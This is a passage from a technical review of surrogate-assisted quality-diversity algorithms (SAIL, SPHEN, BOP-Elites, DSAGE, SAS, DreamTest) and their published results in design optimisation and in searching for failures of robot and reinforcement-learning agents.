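k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical scenarios and almost zero once they lie more than about three length scales ℓ apart. Let y hold the scores of the n scenarios simulated so far, shifted to average zero and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The prediction for a new scenario is then a normal distribution with

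mean μ(θ) = kᵀK⁻¹y and variance s(θ)² = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here k is the vector of correlations between the new scenario and the simulated ones, and K is the n by n matrix of correlations among the simulated ones.

Suppose the model is given a single scenario, with a score of 2. One length scale away, the correlation is 0.61, so the model predicts 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length scales away, it predicts 0.02 with a standard deviation of almost 1, because the observed score provides almost no information at that distance. The fitting procedure chooses the length scales that make the observed scores most probable. If each parameter has its own length scale, a very long one indicates that the parameter hardly affects the score.

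Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to decide what to simulate next. It fits the model, simulates the scenario with the highest value of an acquisition function, adds the result to the data, and repeats. One acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, μ(θ) + κ·s(θ), which treats uncertain scenarios optimistically. A larger κ makes the search explore more. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new score would exceed the best score so far, y*, counting a worse score as zero:

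EI(θ) = (μ − y*)·Φ((μ − y*)/s) + s·φ((μ − y*)/s).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

### SAIL: an archive filled by the model

Surrogate-assisted illumination (SAIL) brought this idea to MAP-Elites. The description below follows *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018), but is written in terms of scenarios.

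1. Simulate a starting set of scenarios spread evenly over the parameter space.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to their objective values.
3. Run MAP-Elites on the model, with the upper confidence bound as the objective. This fills an "acquisition map" without any simulations.
4. Pick cells spread evenly over this map, simulate the scenarios in them, and add the results to the data. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
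5. Run MAP-Elites on the model once more, now with the predicted mean as the objective. The result is a "prediction map".

SAIL does not use expected improvement because it would compare candidates in every cell with a single best score. In a cell where even the highest-scoring scenario is mild, no candidate could be expected to beat the worst failure found anywhere, so the search would never go there.

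In the original experiment, the task was to design low-drag aircraft wing profiles with ten parameters, and the archive had 625 cells. SAIL used 1,000 evaluations, while MAP-Elites did not produce designs of similar quality with 100,000. CMA-ES, run separately in each cell, needed about as many evaluations for one cell as SAIL used for all of them. About 90% of the drag predictions in the prediction map were within 5% of the true value. In a harder task, designing recumbent-bicycle shells with 16 parameters, most predictions were still within 5%.

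SAIL models only the objective. Step 3 places about 10,000 candidates in cells each time, so the measures must be quick to compute. The distance between two bottles is quick to compute, but measuring how two cooks share their work requires a simulation.

### SPHEN: predicted measures

*Designing Air Flow with Surrogate-assisted Phenotypic Niching* (Hagg, Wilde and colleagues, 2021) removed this restriction. Its algorithm, SPHEN, follows the same steps but also fits a Gaussian process to each measure and puts a candidate in the cell that matches its predicted measures.

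SPHEN does not use the uncertainty of these measure predictions. Hagg and colleagues argue that the models only need to be accurate for high-scoring solutions, which tend to occupy a small part of the parameter space. The search for high scores collects data there, so the measure models improve without simulations chosen for that purpose.

Wrong cell predictions still leave holes in the final map, because two solutions predicted to be in different cells may belong in the same one. Searching with 32 by 32 cells and then merging them into 16 by 16 filled most of the holes.

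On a test task with eight-sided shapes, SPHEN used 1,024 evaluations and SAIL about 2.1 million. Nearly all of SAIL's were computations of a measure, each of which this comparison counts as an evaluation. MAP-Elites used 65,536 evaluations and found better solutions than either. The main experiment was to design building shapes for their effect on air flow, and each simulation took ten minutes. SPHEN produced 494 designs in 23 hours, and Hagg and colleagues estimate that MAP-Elites would have taken two months.

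### BOP-Elites: the expected gain over all cells

SAIL and SPHEN fill a map with promising candidates and then simulate a sample of them, which can include candidates for cells with little room for improvement. BOP-Elites instead simulates the one scenario expected to add most to the archive. *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Algorithm for Quality-Diversity Search* (Kent and Branke, 2020) introduced its acquisition function and tested it on functions with one parameter. *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a full algorithm.

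Like SPHEN, BOP-Elites models the objective and the measures, but it uses the uncertainty of both. For every cell r, it computes the probability that the scenario will land there, given the data D so far. With several measures, this is the product of the probabilities that each measure falls within the cell's limits, which assumes that the prediction errors are independent. It also computes the expected improvement over that cell's own elite, whose score is eᵣ, or zero if the cell is empty:

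EIᵣ(θ) = (μ − eᵣ)·Φ((μ − eᵣ)/s) + s·φ((μ − eᵣ)/s).

The acquisition function, the Expected Joint Improvement of Elites, adds up the products over all cells:

EJIE(θ) = Σᵣ P(θ → r | D)·EIᵣ(θ).

Suppose the model predicts a score of 7 for a scenario, with a standard deviation of 2, and two cells are possible.

| Cell | Probability | Score of its elite | Expected improvement | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
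| A | 0.7 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 5.00 | 1.50 |

The total is about 1.78, and 84% of it comes from cell B, although the scenario will probably land in A. SPHEN would have assigned the scenario to a single cell based on its predicted measures. If that cell was A, it would have missed the likely gain in B.

EJIE is the expected increase in the QD-score from one more simulation, so, unlike CMA-ME's two-stage ranking, it can place a large improvement in an occupied cell above a mild failure in an empty one. BOP-Elites tends to fill the cells with the highest scores first.

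Cells that no scenario can reach cause trouble. If B were such a cell, it would stay empty, and its expected improvement would be 7.00. The total would rise to 2.38, and the search would keep simulating scenarios near the edge of the reachable region for a gain it can never collect. Kent and colleagues therefore ignore cells whose probability is below a cut-off ω and divide by the probability that remains:

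EJIE⁺(θ) = Σᵣ ρᵣ·EIᵣ(θ) / Σᵣ ρᵣ,

where ρᵣ is the cell's probability if it exceeds ω, and zero otherwise. Once ω passes 0.3, only cell A counts and the value drops to 0.40. The cut-off starts at one divided by the number of cells and rises as data accumulate. With four parameters and 625 cells, it goes from 0.0016 to about 0.18 after 1,250 evaluations, before corrections for wrong predictions.

### The 2023 experiments

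Kent and colleagues tested BOP-Elites on five kinds of problem: synthetic functions, the standard test functions Mishra's Bird and Rosenbrock, a planar arm with four joints, and the airfoil task from the SAIL study. The synthetic functions were random draws from a Gaussian process, so they suit the model perfectly. They had one measure, while the other problems had two.

BOP-Elites, the earlier surrogate method and one version of MAP-Elites each had 1,250 evaluations for an archive of 25 by 25 cells (25 cells for the synthetic functions). The earlier surrogate method was SAIL on the airfoil, where the measures were known, and SPHEN on the other problems. MAP-Elites also ran with 50,000 evaluations, as did Sobol sampling, which spreads samples evenly over the parameter space. The table gives the mean QD-score of the evaluated solutions over 100 runs, with synthetic scores relative to the best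 result on each function.

| Problem | Parameters | BOP-Elites | SPHEN or SAIL | MAP-Elites | MAP-Elites, 50,000 | Sobol, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mishra's Bird | 2 | 79,973 | 68,587 | 25,474 | 79,034 | 79,536 |
| Planar arm | 4 | 500 | 464 | 140 | 493 | 267 |
| Rosenbrock | 6 | 903,548 | 822,087 | 254,850 | 899,303 | 543,038 |
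| Airfoil | 10 | 2,207 | 1,833 | 293 | 2,059 | 1,341 |

BOP-Elites scored highest on every problem, even against methods with 40 times as many evaluations. The results with 10 by 10 cells and 1,000 evaluations were similar. With 1,250 evaluations, MAP-Elites runs only 25 generations of 50 children, so its 50,000-evaluation column is a more informative baseline. The comparison omits CMA-ME and CMA-MAE, so it doesn't show how many evaluations a Gaussian process saves over an adaptive emitter.

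The airfoil result also qualifies SAIL's original claim, because MAP-Elites with 50,000 evaluations beat SAIL, whose prediction map scored 1,875. The two studies used different metrics and implementations, and the number of evaluations SAIL saves evidently depends on such details. Part of BOP-Elites' lead on this task comes from an extra classifier that predicts which designs are invalid. BOP-Elites tried an average of 83 invalid designs per run, compared with 373 for SAIL.

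### Simulated and predicted archives

An observed archive contains only scenarios that the simulator has run. A predicted archive, which SAIL calls a prediction map, contains the scenario with the highest predicted score for each cell, and most of these scenarios have never been simulated. The predicted score can be wrong, or the scenario can belong in a different cell. Choosing the highest prediction for each cell also favours scenarios whose scores the model overestimates.

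A predicted archive can be much fuller than an observed one, which holds at most one solution per simulation. Kent and colleagues tested this on an archive of 50 by 50 cells with a budget of 1,250 evaluations, enough to fill at most half the cells. They ran BOP-Elites on a coarser archive of 25 by 25 cells, then used the resulting models to predict a solution for each of the 2,500 fine cells, a procedure they call upscaling. The table gives the true QD-scores, calculated by evaluating the predicted solutions and counting any that land in the wrong cell as zero.

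| Archive of 50 by 50 cells | Mishra's Bird | Planar arm | Rosenbrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOP-Elites, observed | 149,000 | 987 | 1,600,000 |
| BOP-Elites, predicted | 305,000 | 1,016 | 2,930,000 |
| SPHEN, predicted | 307,000 | 1,643 | 3,270,000 |
| BOP-Elites, upscaled | 308,000 | 1,765 | 3,330,000 |
| MAP-Elites, 50,000 evaluations | 302,000 | 1,742 | 3,240,000 |

Upscaling slightly outperformed MAP-Elites, even though MAP-Elites had 40 times the budget. The paper's table labels the SPHEN rows "SAIL", but these runs had to model the measures. Training directly on the fine archive worked much less well for the arm, because BOP-Elites concentrated its evaluations on the highest-scoring cells and learned little about the rest. The coarse archive forced it to spread its evaluations out. On Mishra's Bird, Sobol sampling with 50,000 evaluations scored highest, at 310,000, because the measures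 are the two parameters, so sampling the parameters evenly also samples the measures evenly.

These scores measure how good the predictions turned out to be, which a tester can find out only by simulating them. Checking a full archive of 2,500 predictions would take twice as many simulations as the search. A tester could instead check the cells with the worst predicted failures and report the rest as unchecked predictions, which shouldn't count as failures found.

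### Where the approach breaks down

Gaussian processes lose their advantage as the number of parameters grows, because scenarios end up farther apart. If every parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.5, two random scenarios at a typical distance have a correlation of 0.51 with two parameters, 0.05 with nine and about 0.001 with twenty. The model is then uncertain almost everywhere. *Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions* (Perera, Neumann and Neumann, 2025) notes that with 20 or more parameters, a search guided by such a model may explore too much and run out of budget before it finds good solutions. The paper puts the practical limit of BOP-Elites at about ten parameters.

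Their remedy is to search within a small box around the best solution so far. The box grows after successes and shrinks after failures. They tested this method on functions with up to 20 parameters, but it looks for solutions that differ in their parameters rather than in their measures. A problem with many parameters can also be easier than it looks if only a few of them matter, because long length scales effectively remove the rest from the model.

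The data set also has to stay small, because fitting the model requires inverting the matrix K, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points. Ten times as many simulations therefore need about a thousand times as much computing. Gaier and colleagues consider exact calculations infeasible beyond a few thousand points, fewer than the 10,000 scenarios in the joystick study. Approximations can raise this limit.

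BOP-Elites also chooses one scenario at a time, so it can't use many processors at once. Running 1,250 joystick scenarios in sequence would take over four hours, far longer than the original study needed to run 10,000 in parallel. The method is worth using only when computing power is scarce or each simulation is much slower.

Failure scores often violate the smoothness assumption. If moving a bottle by a centimetre turns a five-second success into a ten-second timeout, a smooth model predicts values in between. It may also fit a short length scale to follow the jump, which makes its predictions less certain everywhere else. The model also doesn't account for the 10-second limit on scores. For a cell that already holds a timeout, a prediction of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1 gives an expected improvement of 0.20, although no improvement is possible. A tester can exclude such cells from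 the sum to avoid wasting simulations on them.

The model also needs to change when scores are noisy. Kent and colleagues' model assumes exact scores and passes through every data point, so it would slope steeply between two similar scenarios with failure rates of 0.25 and 0.75. Adding the noise variance to the diagonal of K lets the model average over such differences, but expected improvement would still compare each candidate with an elite whose recorded score may be partly due to chance. Kent and colleagues leave noisy problems to future work.

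The method also did not handle discrete parameters. *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems* (2023) extends it to categorical parameters and to constraints that are themselves slow to evaluate, which would suit scenarios with a choice of objects or instructions.

### Gaussian processes in agent testing

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, adapt the model to failures that either happen or don't. They use a kernel that allows rougher functions and pass the model's output through a logistic curve to get a failure probability p. In each round, they simulate one scenario where the model is uncertain, one near the predicted failure boundary (where p(1 − p) is highest) and one from the predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in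 operation, although the first two do so less as the search goes on.

They applied this to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the approach angle and distance to the runway. The method estimates the probability of failure, but it has no measures or cells, and most of its test problems had only two parameters.

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot model on a real arm. They varied the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint in three tasks and ran all 2,331 valid combinations, at about a minute each. They then replayed these results to compare ways of choosing 100 trials per task. Choosing 30 trials at random and the rest to reduce a surrogate model's uncertainty typically matched the accuracy of fully random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. This saving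 is far smaller than those on the design tasks, partly because the goal was to predict performance across all combinations, which random trials already do fairly well. An ensemble of neural networks was a better surrogate than the Gaussian process.

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to find driving scenarios, such as those with a short time to collision, again without an archive. Other recent agent tests have moved to neural surrogates, including *DreamTest* (2026) and the human-robot searches that Nikolaidis describes.

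No published study appears to have combined a Gaussian process with a quality-diversity archive to search for an agent's failures. The evidence for SAIL, SPHEN and BOP-Elites comes entirely from engineering design and test functions. *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics* (Hagg, Gaier and colleagues, 2025) still presents the approach as a tool for engineers. Drag usually changes gradually with the shape of a wing, so a smooth model suits these tasks better than it suits most failure searches.

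The three-box task is the best candidate among the failure searches described so far, because it has only six parameters and each simulation takes a couple of minutes. Running a thousand simulations in sequence would take about 33 hours, and a Gaussian process could handle that much data. Q-DEG has a similarly small budget, but its 25 parameters and coarse, noisy failure rates make it a poor fit.

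## Neural surrogates trained during the search

A neural network can learn from far more simulations than a Gaussian process, and its input can be an entire game level. However, an ordinary network doesn't estimate the uncertainty of its predictions, so the search has no way to identify the unreliable ones. Searches with neural surrogates find errors by simulating the scenarios with the best predicted scores, then retrain the network on the results.

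### Two loops

*Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic procedure as DSA-ME. Described in terms of scenarios, it works as follows.

1. Simulate some random scenarios. Add the results to a data set and to the true archive.
2. Train a network on the data set to predict the objective and the measures.
3. Start an empty surrogate archive and run a complete quality-diversity search, with the network in place of the simulator.
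4. Simulate scenarios from the surrogate archive. Add the results to the data set and offer them to the true archive. Return to step 2 until the simulation budget runs out.

Step 3 is the inner loop, and steps 2 to 4 are the outer loop. A wrong prediction can waste a simulation, but it can't put a false failure into the true archive, because that archive holds only scenarios that have been simulated.

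As with a Gaussian process, the search tends to pick scenarios that the network overestimates. Suppose 100 candidates compete for a cell of the surrogate archive. All of them would score 5 in the simulator, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winner's predicted score will be about 7.5, only because the network overestimated it the most. An optimiser makes this worse because it also moves towards regions where the network overestimates.

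More random training data would seldom correct these errors, because random scenarios rarely resemble the ones the search picks. Simulating the winner reveals its true score of 5, and after retraining, similar scenarios should no longer win. If the next inner loop finds another overestimated region, the next batch of simulations corrects it too. Underestimates can last longer, because a severe failure that the network rates as mild may never win a cell and so never be simulated.

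Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on Hearthstone. They used the same objective and measures as in the CMA-ME experiment, but kept the player fixed and varied the deck, which had 30 cards drawn from a set of 180. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites without a surrogate | 14.4% | 137 |
| Neural network trained once, on 10,000 random decks | 21.6% | 195 |
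| Linear model retrained during the search | 27.9% | 276 |
| Neural network retrained during the search (DSA-ME) | 31.9% | 339 |

The retrained linear model beat the neural network trained on random decks, so here the choice of training data mattered more than the type of model. A network taken from a finished DSA-ME run and then left unchanged did even better in a new search than DSA-ME itself. The gain therefore comes from accurate predictions, not from the network changing all the time. (That network had already used up the simulations of a whole run.)

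Starting step 3 with an empty archive each time gave higher coverage and QD-score than keeping one surrogate archive for the whole run. When Zhang and colleagues simulated every deck from one surrogate archive, only 3% landed in the predicted cell. Many landed in the same cells as others, and only 44% survived in the resulting archive, which had gaps throughout. Nikolaidis explains that the network changes after each round, so each surrogate archive tends to fill different cells of the true one, and together they cover it densely.

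### DSAGE: predicting where the agent goes

Predicting how an agent behaves in a new environment is harder for a network, because moving one wall can change the agent's whole route. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) introduces DSAGE, which makes two changes to the procedure.

The first change splits the prediction into two stages. One network predicts from the layout how often the agent will visit each tile. A second network uses the layout and this map of visits to predict the objective and the measures. The map needs no extra simulations because the simulator can record the visits during runs it already performs.

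The second change is to simulate only part of the surrogate archive. DSAGE divides the archive into blocks of neighbouring cells and simulates one random scenario from each block. The outer loop can then run many more times on the same budget.

Bhatt and colleagues tested DSAGE on mazes of 16 by 16 tiles, each either wall or empty, with MAP-Elites in the inner loop. The agent was the best of four trained with different random seeds using ACCEL, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new mazes while training the agent. It saw only the 5 by 5 tiles around it, and it always reached the goal in three standard test mazes. The objective was 1 if the maze had a solution and 0 otherwise. The measures were the number of walls and the agent's average path length over 50 runs, where a run that never reached the goal counted as 648 steps.

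The path-length measure spreads the mazes from quick successes to timeouts, even though this objective does not reward failure. The objective avoids impossible tests because a maze scores 1 only if it has a solution, and an optimal agent can finish any solvable maze of this size within 648 steps. In one maze with very few walls, the agent got stuck in the top half and never found the goal. In another, from a run with different measures, it saw the goal several times but never found a way around the wall in front of it.

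In the other test, a GAN with a 32-dimensional latent space generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels, and the A* agent from the earlier latent-space search played them. CMA-ME ran in the inner loop. The objective was the share of the level the agent completed, and the measures were the numbers of sky tiles and jumps.

The table gives the QD-score and coverage after 100,000 simulated mazes or 10,000 simulated Mario levels, averaged over five runs.

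| Version | Maze | Mario |
|---|---|---|
| DSAGE | 16,447; 40% | 4,362; 30% |
| Without the map of visits | 14,205; 34% | 4,067; 30% |
| Simulating the whole surrogate archive | 14,568; 35% | 2,045; 16% |
| With neither change | 11,740; 28% | 1,306; 11% |

On the mazes, DSAGE scored 57% higher than MAP-Elites without a surrogate, which reached 10,481. DSAGE matched that score after about 34,000 simulations, a third of the budget. On Mario, DSAGE reached a score of 1,306 after about 2,460 simulations, while CMA-ME without a surrogate needed 5,760. The version of DSAGE with neither change needed all 10,000 simulations to reach that score and finished significantly below CMA-ME, so using a poor surrogate can give worse results than using none.

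Predicting the map of visits first helps when the measure can be computed from the map. Path length is a rescaled sum of the visits, and its average error fell from about 152 steps to 97 when the network predicted the map first. Jumps depend on the order of the agent's moves, which the map does not record, and the error for jumps did not fall. In the Hearthstone study, the network also had to predict extra quantities, such as damage dealt and the number of cards drawn, and this lowered the QD-score from 339 to 313.

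Simulating one maze per block gave about 220 rounds of the outer loop instead of six or seven. Each round also trains the network further, which could by itself explain the gain. To test this, Bhatt and colleagues gave the networks in the versions with few rounds the same total number of training passes through the data. Without the map of visits, this raised the maze score from 11,740 to 12,618, still well below the 14,205 from many short rounds, so most of the gain comes from repeatedly correcting the network's errors. Picking mazes at random from the whole surrogate archive scored 15,974, almost as high as picking one per block.

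The predictions were still crude at the end. In the mazes, only 0.06% of the scenarios from a surrogate archive landed in the exact cell predicted, and the average miss was 54 cells. The search can still work despite such errors as long as scenarios with different predicted measures also tend to have different true ones. When Bhatt and colleagues simulated one maze from each block of the archive, 97% landed in distinct cells, compared with 47% when they simulated the whole archive.

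DSAGE needed fewer simulations than MAP-Elites to reach the same score, but apparently not less time. A full maze run took around 30 hours, so DSAGE would have matched MAP-Elites' final score after roughly 10 hours. The versions of DSAGE with few rounds completed all 100,000 simulations in 4 to 5 hours, and MAP-Elites should take no longer, since it has no network to train.

### SAS and DSAS: failures in human-robot tasks

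Bhatt and colleagues (2023) used the same approach to search directly for failures in two tasks. One is the joystick task with two bottles, and the other is the three-box task, in which a person and a robot arm share a workspace. Each box needs its own label, so once the person picks up a label, they can't switch to another box, but the robot can. Six scenario parameters set the positions of the boxes on an L-shaped table. The objective is the completion time, with a limit of 100 seconds.

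The first network now takes the scenario parameters and predicts maps of how long the robot arm and, in the workspace task, the person's hand will be in each place. The second network predicts the objective and the measures from these maps and the scenario parameters. Before each simulation, a mixed-integer program repairs invalid box positions, and the search penalizes larger repairs more heavily.

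The study compares two versions of the algorithm. SAS (surrogate assisted scenario generation) runs CMA-MAE in the inner loop, while DSAS, the differentiable version, runs CMA-MAEGA, a variant that follows gradients of the objective and the measures. The robot simulator provides no gradients, so DSAS gets them from the neural network. Training uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule through the network's layers, to find how the network's error depends on each weight. Backpropagation can also find how the predicted completion time depends on the position of each box.

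The surrogate's gradients are exact for its predictions, but they mislead the search wherever those predictions are wrong. They can still be more useful than exact gradients of the simulator, which do not reflect a jump from a quick success to a timeout. A smooth network turns the jump into a slope that the search can follow.

Bhatt and colleagues ran the workspace task with two pairs of measures. Workspace I uses the smallest distance between two boxes and the highest probability that the robot assigned to a wrong goal. Workspace II uses the length of the robot's path and the total waiting time. The table gives the QD-score after 10,000 simulations, averaged over five runs for SAS and DSAS and ten runs for the others.

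| Algorithm | Joystick | Workspace I | Workspace II |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| SAS | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

Adding the surrogate to CMA-MAE, which gives SAS, raised the QD-score by 17% on the joystick task, 29% on workspace I and 20% on workspace II. On the joystick task, most of SAS's lead over MAP-Elites came from CMA-MAE, which without any surrogate scored 53% more than MAP-Elites. DSAS reached 86% of the 25,000 points possible in the joystick archive. SAS and DSAS found failures with nearly perfect steering and widely spaced bottles, in a region where MAP-Elites found none.

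On workspace II, neither SAS nor DSAS differed significantly from MAP-Elites. When all the boxes are in one part of the table and nobody has to wait, small random shifts of the boxes easily produce different path lengths, so plain mutation fills those cells well. SAS and DSAS found fewer scenarios in those cells, but they found more scenarios and worse failures where the boxes had to be in different parts of the table.

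### Do gradients through the network help?

DSAS was significantly better than SAS on the joystick task and significantly worse on workspace I. The difference on workspace II was not significant (p = 0.07). Bhatt and colleagues conjecture that gradients helped more on the joystick task because it has nine parameters instead of six.

One of the paper's additional experiments counts against this explanation. When the search on workspace I could also change the person's speed and rationality, for eight parameters in total, DSAS was 12% behind SAS, up from 5%. A simpler explanation for the mixed results is that gradients mainly reduce the number of evaluations needed, and evaluations in the inner loop take very little compute. The network's accuracy may matter more. On the joystick task, both measures are formulas of the scenario parameters and the network predicted them almost perfectly, whereas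 its predictions of the wrong-goal probability were off by about 0.09 on average.

In the same experiment, CMA-MAE without a surrogate scored 120,687 and SAS scored 120,790, so the surrogate barely helped. The researchers suspect that small changes in the person's speed or rationality alter the whole interaction, which makes the outcome hard to predict. With a different assistance method on the joystick task, however, SAS and DSAS again beat all the baselines.

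### Time on the clock and replays on a real arm

On the workspace task, where a simulation takes a couple of minutes, SAS and DSAS also reached high scores in less wall-clock time than the baselines. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a first for surrogate-assisted scenario generation. On the joystick task, where a simulation takes only seconds, SAS and DSAS took longer than the baselines to reach the same scores because training and querying the network took hours. Bhatt and colleagues recommend surrogates only when simulations are slow.

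Q-DEG, a recent search from the same laboratory, uses no surrogate. Zhao and colleagues run the robot model in the simulator for every environment. A surrogate could be trained on at most 800 environments, and it would have to predict the robot model's internal activations as well as its failures.

Bhatt and colleagues replayed four workspace scenarios on a real Kinova arm, with a person copying the simulated movements.

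- The robot starts towards the box that the person is also heading for and has to travel all the way back to another one.
- The arm comes close to its joint limits and has to replan, the delay described earlier.
- The robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong box and slows down, but loses little time. The whole task took 77 seconds, about average.
- The person and the robot work smoothly until both need the same last box, and one has to wait.

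The first failure comes from how the robot adds up probabilities. For each box the person might want, the robot picks the nearest other box it could work on. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the person's true goal, box 2, and 0.3 to each of the other two boxes. If the robot would pick box 2 when the person wants either of those, the total weight for going to box 2 is 0.6. The robot then moves mainly towards box 2, even though it assigns that box the highest probability of being the person's goal.

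As with the joystick replays, this does not show how often such failures would happen. The researchers note that a user study would need very many participants to observe them.

### DreamTest: imagining the whole run

DSAGE and SAS use some of their simulations to generate training data. An agent trained by reinforcement learning already has such data in its training log, which records thousands of episodes, including failures. *INDAGO-NEXUS*, the method in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), trains a small network on this log to predict from the starting configuration alone whether the agent will fail. It then searches for configurations that are likely to make the agent fail and that differ from those already selected.

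*DreamTest*, from October 2026, also uses the record of what happened at each step. Its surrogate is a world model, a network that learns how a situation develops from one step to the next. Given a configuration, such as the shape of a road, it generates an initial state and then repeatedly predicts the agent's next action and the state that follows. At each step t, it also predicts the probability p_t that the episode ends there and a failure score y_t between 0 and 1 in case it does. The score of an imagined run is

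p₁·y₁ + p₂·y₂ + … + p_T·y_T.

If a car has a 30% chance of stopping at a bend with a failure score of 0.9, and otherwise reaches the end with a failure score of 0.1, the run scores 0.3·0.9 + 0.7·0.1 = 0.34. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined runs.

The experiments used three agents: a car that parks, a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, and DonkeyCar, a small car that follows a road by camera. The configurations have between 24 and 47 parameters. Each method proposed 50 configurations, which the simulator then ran once each. A failure counted as new only if its configuration did not match that of any failure in the training log.

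Prediction quality in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. This is the share of flagged configurations that really fail, averaged over all levels of strictness in flagging. A random ranking would get a score equal to the failure rate. The figures for new failures come from groups of ten models, each with its best search method.

| Agent | Failure rate | Prediction, DreamTest | Prediction, best other surrogate | New failures in 50, DreamTest | New failures in 50, best other surrogate |
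|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.120 | 0.061 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 0.198 | 0.177 | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 0.422 | 0.304 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The differences on the humanoid are not statistically significant. Random testing and a fuzzer without a surrogate found at most four new failures on the humanoid and fewer than one on the other two. One of the other surrogates, a Gaussian process, scored only 0.048, 0.148 and 0.247 for prediction.

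Simulating the run in the world model matters most when failure develops over time. When a simple classifier instead predicted failure directly from the world model's representation of the configuration, prediction quality on DonkeyCar, measured against logged outcomes, fell from 0.393 to 0.177. On the humanoid, it hardly changed, because the initial joint positions and speeds largely determine whether the robot falls.

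DreamTest searches only for configurations with high failure scores. It is not an archive method, since it has no measures or cells. To assess variety afterwards, the researchers grouped the new failures by how the runs unfolded, for example by how the car drifted from the centre of the road, using every number of groups from 2 to 40. When DreamTest simply ranked 3,000 random configurations and proposed the top ones, its failures generally covered the most groups, although several other surrogates covered more on DonkeyCar when the groups were few and broad.

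A genetic search with the same surrogate did much worse on DonkeyCar. It started from failures in the training log and mutated them towards higher scores. On average, 36.8 of its 50 proposals failed, but 33.0 of these were exact repeats of known failures. The remaining 3.8 covered 1.1 groups, whereas simple ranking found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. According to *DreamTest*, a likely explanation is that the accurate surrogate identified the dangerous region around each starting road so precisely that the search never left it. The same genetic search found more new failures with some less accurate surrogates, possibly because their noisier scores helped it drift away from these regions.

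An archive would limit such repetition, because identical crashes fall in the same cell and only one is kept. The imagined runs could also provide the measures, such as where the car leaves the road, before any simulation. DreamTest trains its model only once, but the 50 results could be used to train it further, as in DSAGE.

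## Comparing the variants on cost, coverage and reliability

The largest published gains in coverage come from tasks that don't test an agent. On a mathematical function with 1,000 parameters, CMA-MEGA filled every cell, while line mutation filled 14%. On wing profiles, BOP-Elites outscored MAP-Elites with a fortieth of the evaluations. Failure searches usually lack smooth scores, and Nikolaidis notes that they usually lack gradients too, so gains this large can't be assumed for them.

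Searches for robot controllers do use simulators, and their results are more mixed. PPGA far outperformed earlier methods on a simulated humanoid, but CMA-MEGA with estimated gradients did no better than the simpler PGA-MAP-Elites. These searches also reward good performance, which tends to have finer gradations than failure.

Failure-search studies make up the smallest group. Most, including the joystick study by Fontaine and Nikolaidis and the Q-DEG study by Zhao and colleagues, compare one quality-diversity algorithm with methods without an archive. These comparisons support using an archive, but they don't help a tester choose between archive algorithms.

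### The fullest comparison on failures

The 2023 study by Bhatt and colleagues compares five archive algorithms on failures, giving each 10,000 evaluations on the same archives, in three main settings and two additional ones. In one additional setting, the robot follows the joystick until it is confident of the goal and then takes over. In the other, the search can also change the person's speed and rationality in the three-box task. The table gives the change in QD-score from each successive addition to the search.

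| Setting | MAP-Elites instead of random search | CMA-MAE instead of MAP-Elites | Adding a neural surrogate (SAS) | Adding the surrogate's gradients (DSAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | +22% | +53% | +17% | +2% |
| Joystick, robot takes over | +22% | +40% | +21% | +1% |
| Workspace I | +9% | +29% | +29% | −5% |
| Workspace I, variable person | +24% | +49% | 0% | −12% |
| Workspace II | +33% | −15% | +20% | +3% |

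Switching to CMA-MAE gave the largest improvement, or tied with the surrogate for it, in four of the five settings, and made results worse in the fifth. The surrogate improved results by about 20% or more in four settings. Using the surrogate's gradients added at most 3%, so a tester could leave them out and lose little.

MAP-Elites used plain Gaussian mutation in this study. Line mutation did better on the benchmark functions, so CMA-MAE's advantage over the best simple alternative may be smaller than the table suggests. The laboratory that ran the comparison also developed CMA-MAE, and most of the evidence for emitters in failure search comes from its work. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* is by a separate group, but it did not test adaptive emitters.

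A higher QD-score doesn't necessarily mean that the search has found new kinds of failure. When the search could also change the person's behaviour, CMA-MAE's score on workspace I rose by 38%, but the failures fell into broadly the same categories as before.

### Why coverage figures from different papers don't compare

On the distorted sphere benchmark with 100 parameters, MAP-Elites covered 15.6% of the archive in the 2019 CMA-ME paper and 50.8% in the 2022 CMA-MAE paper. The results differ partly because the earlier archive had 250,000 cells and the later one had 10,000. The number of cells also limits the coverage a small search can reach. For example, Q-DEG's 800 environments can fill at most 8% of its 10,000 cells.

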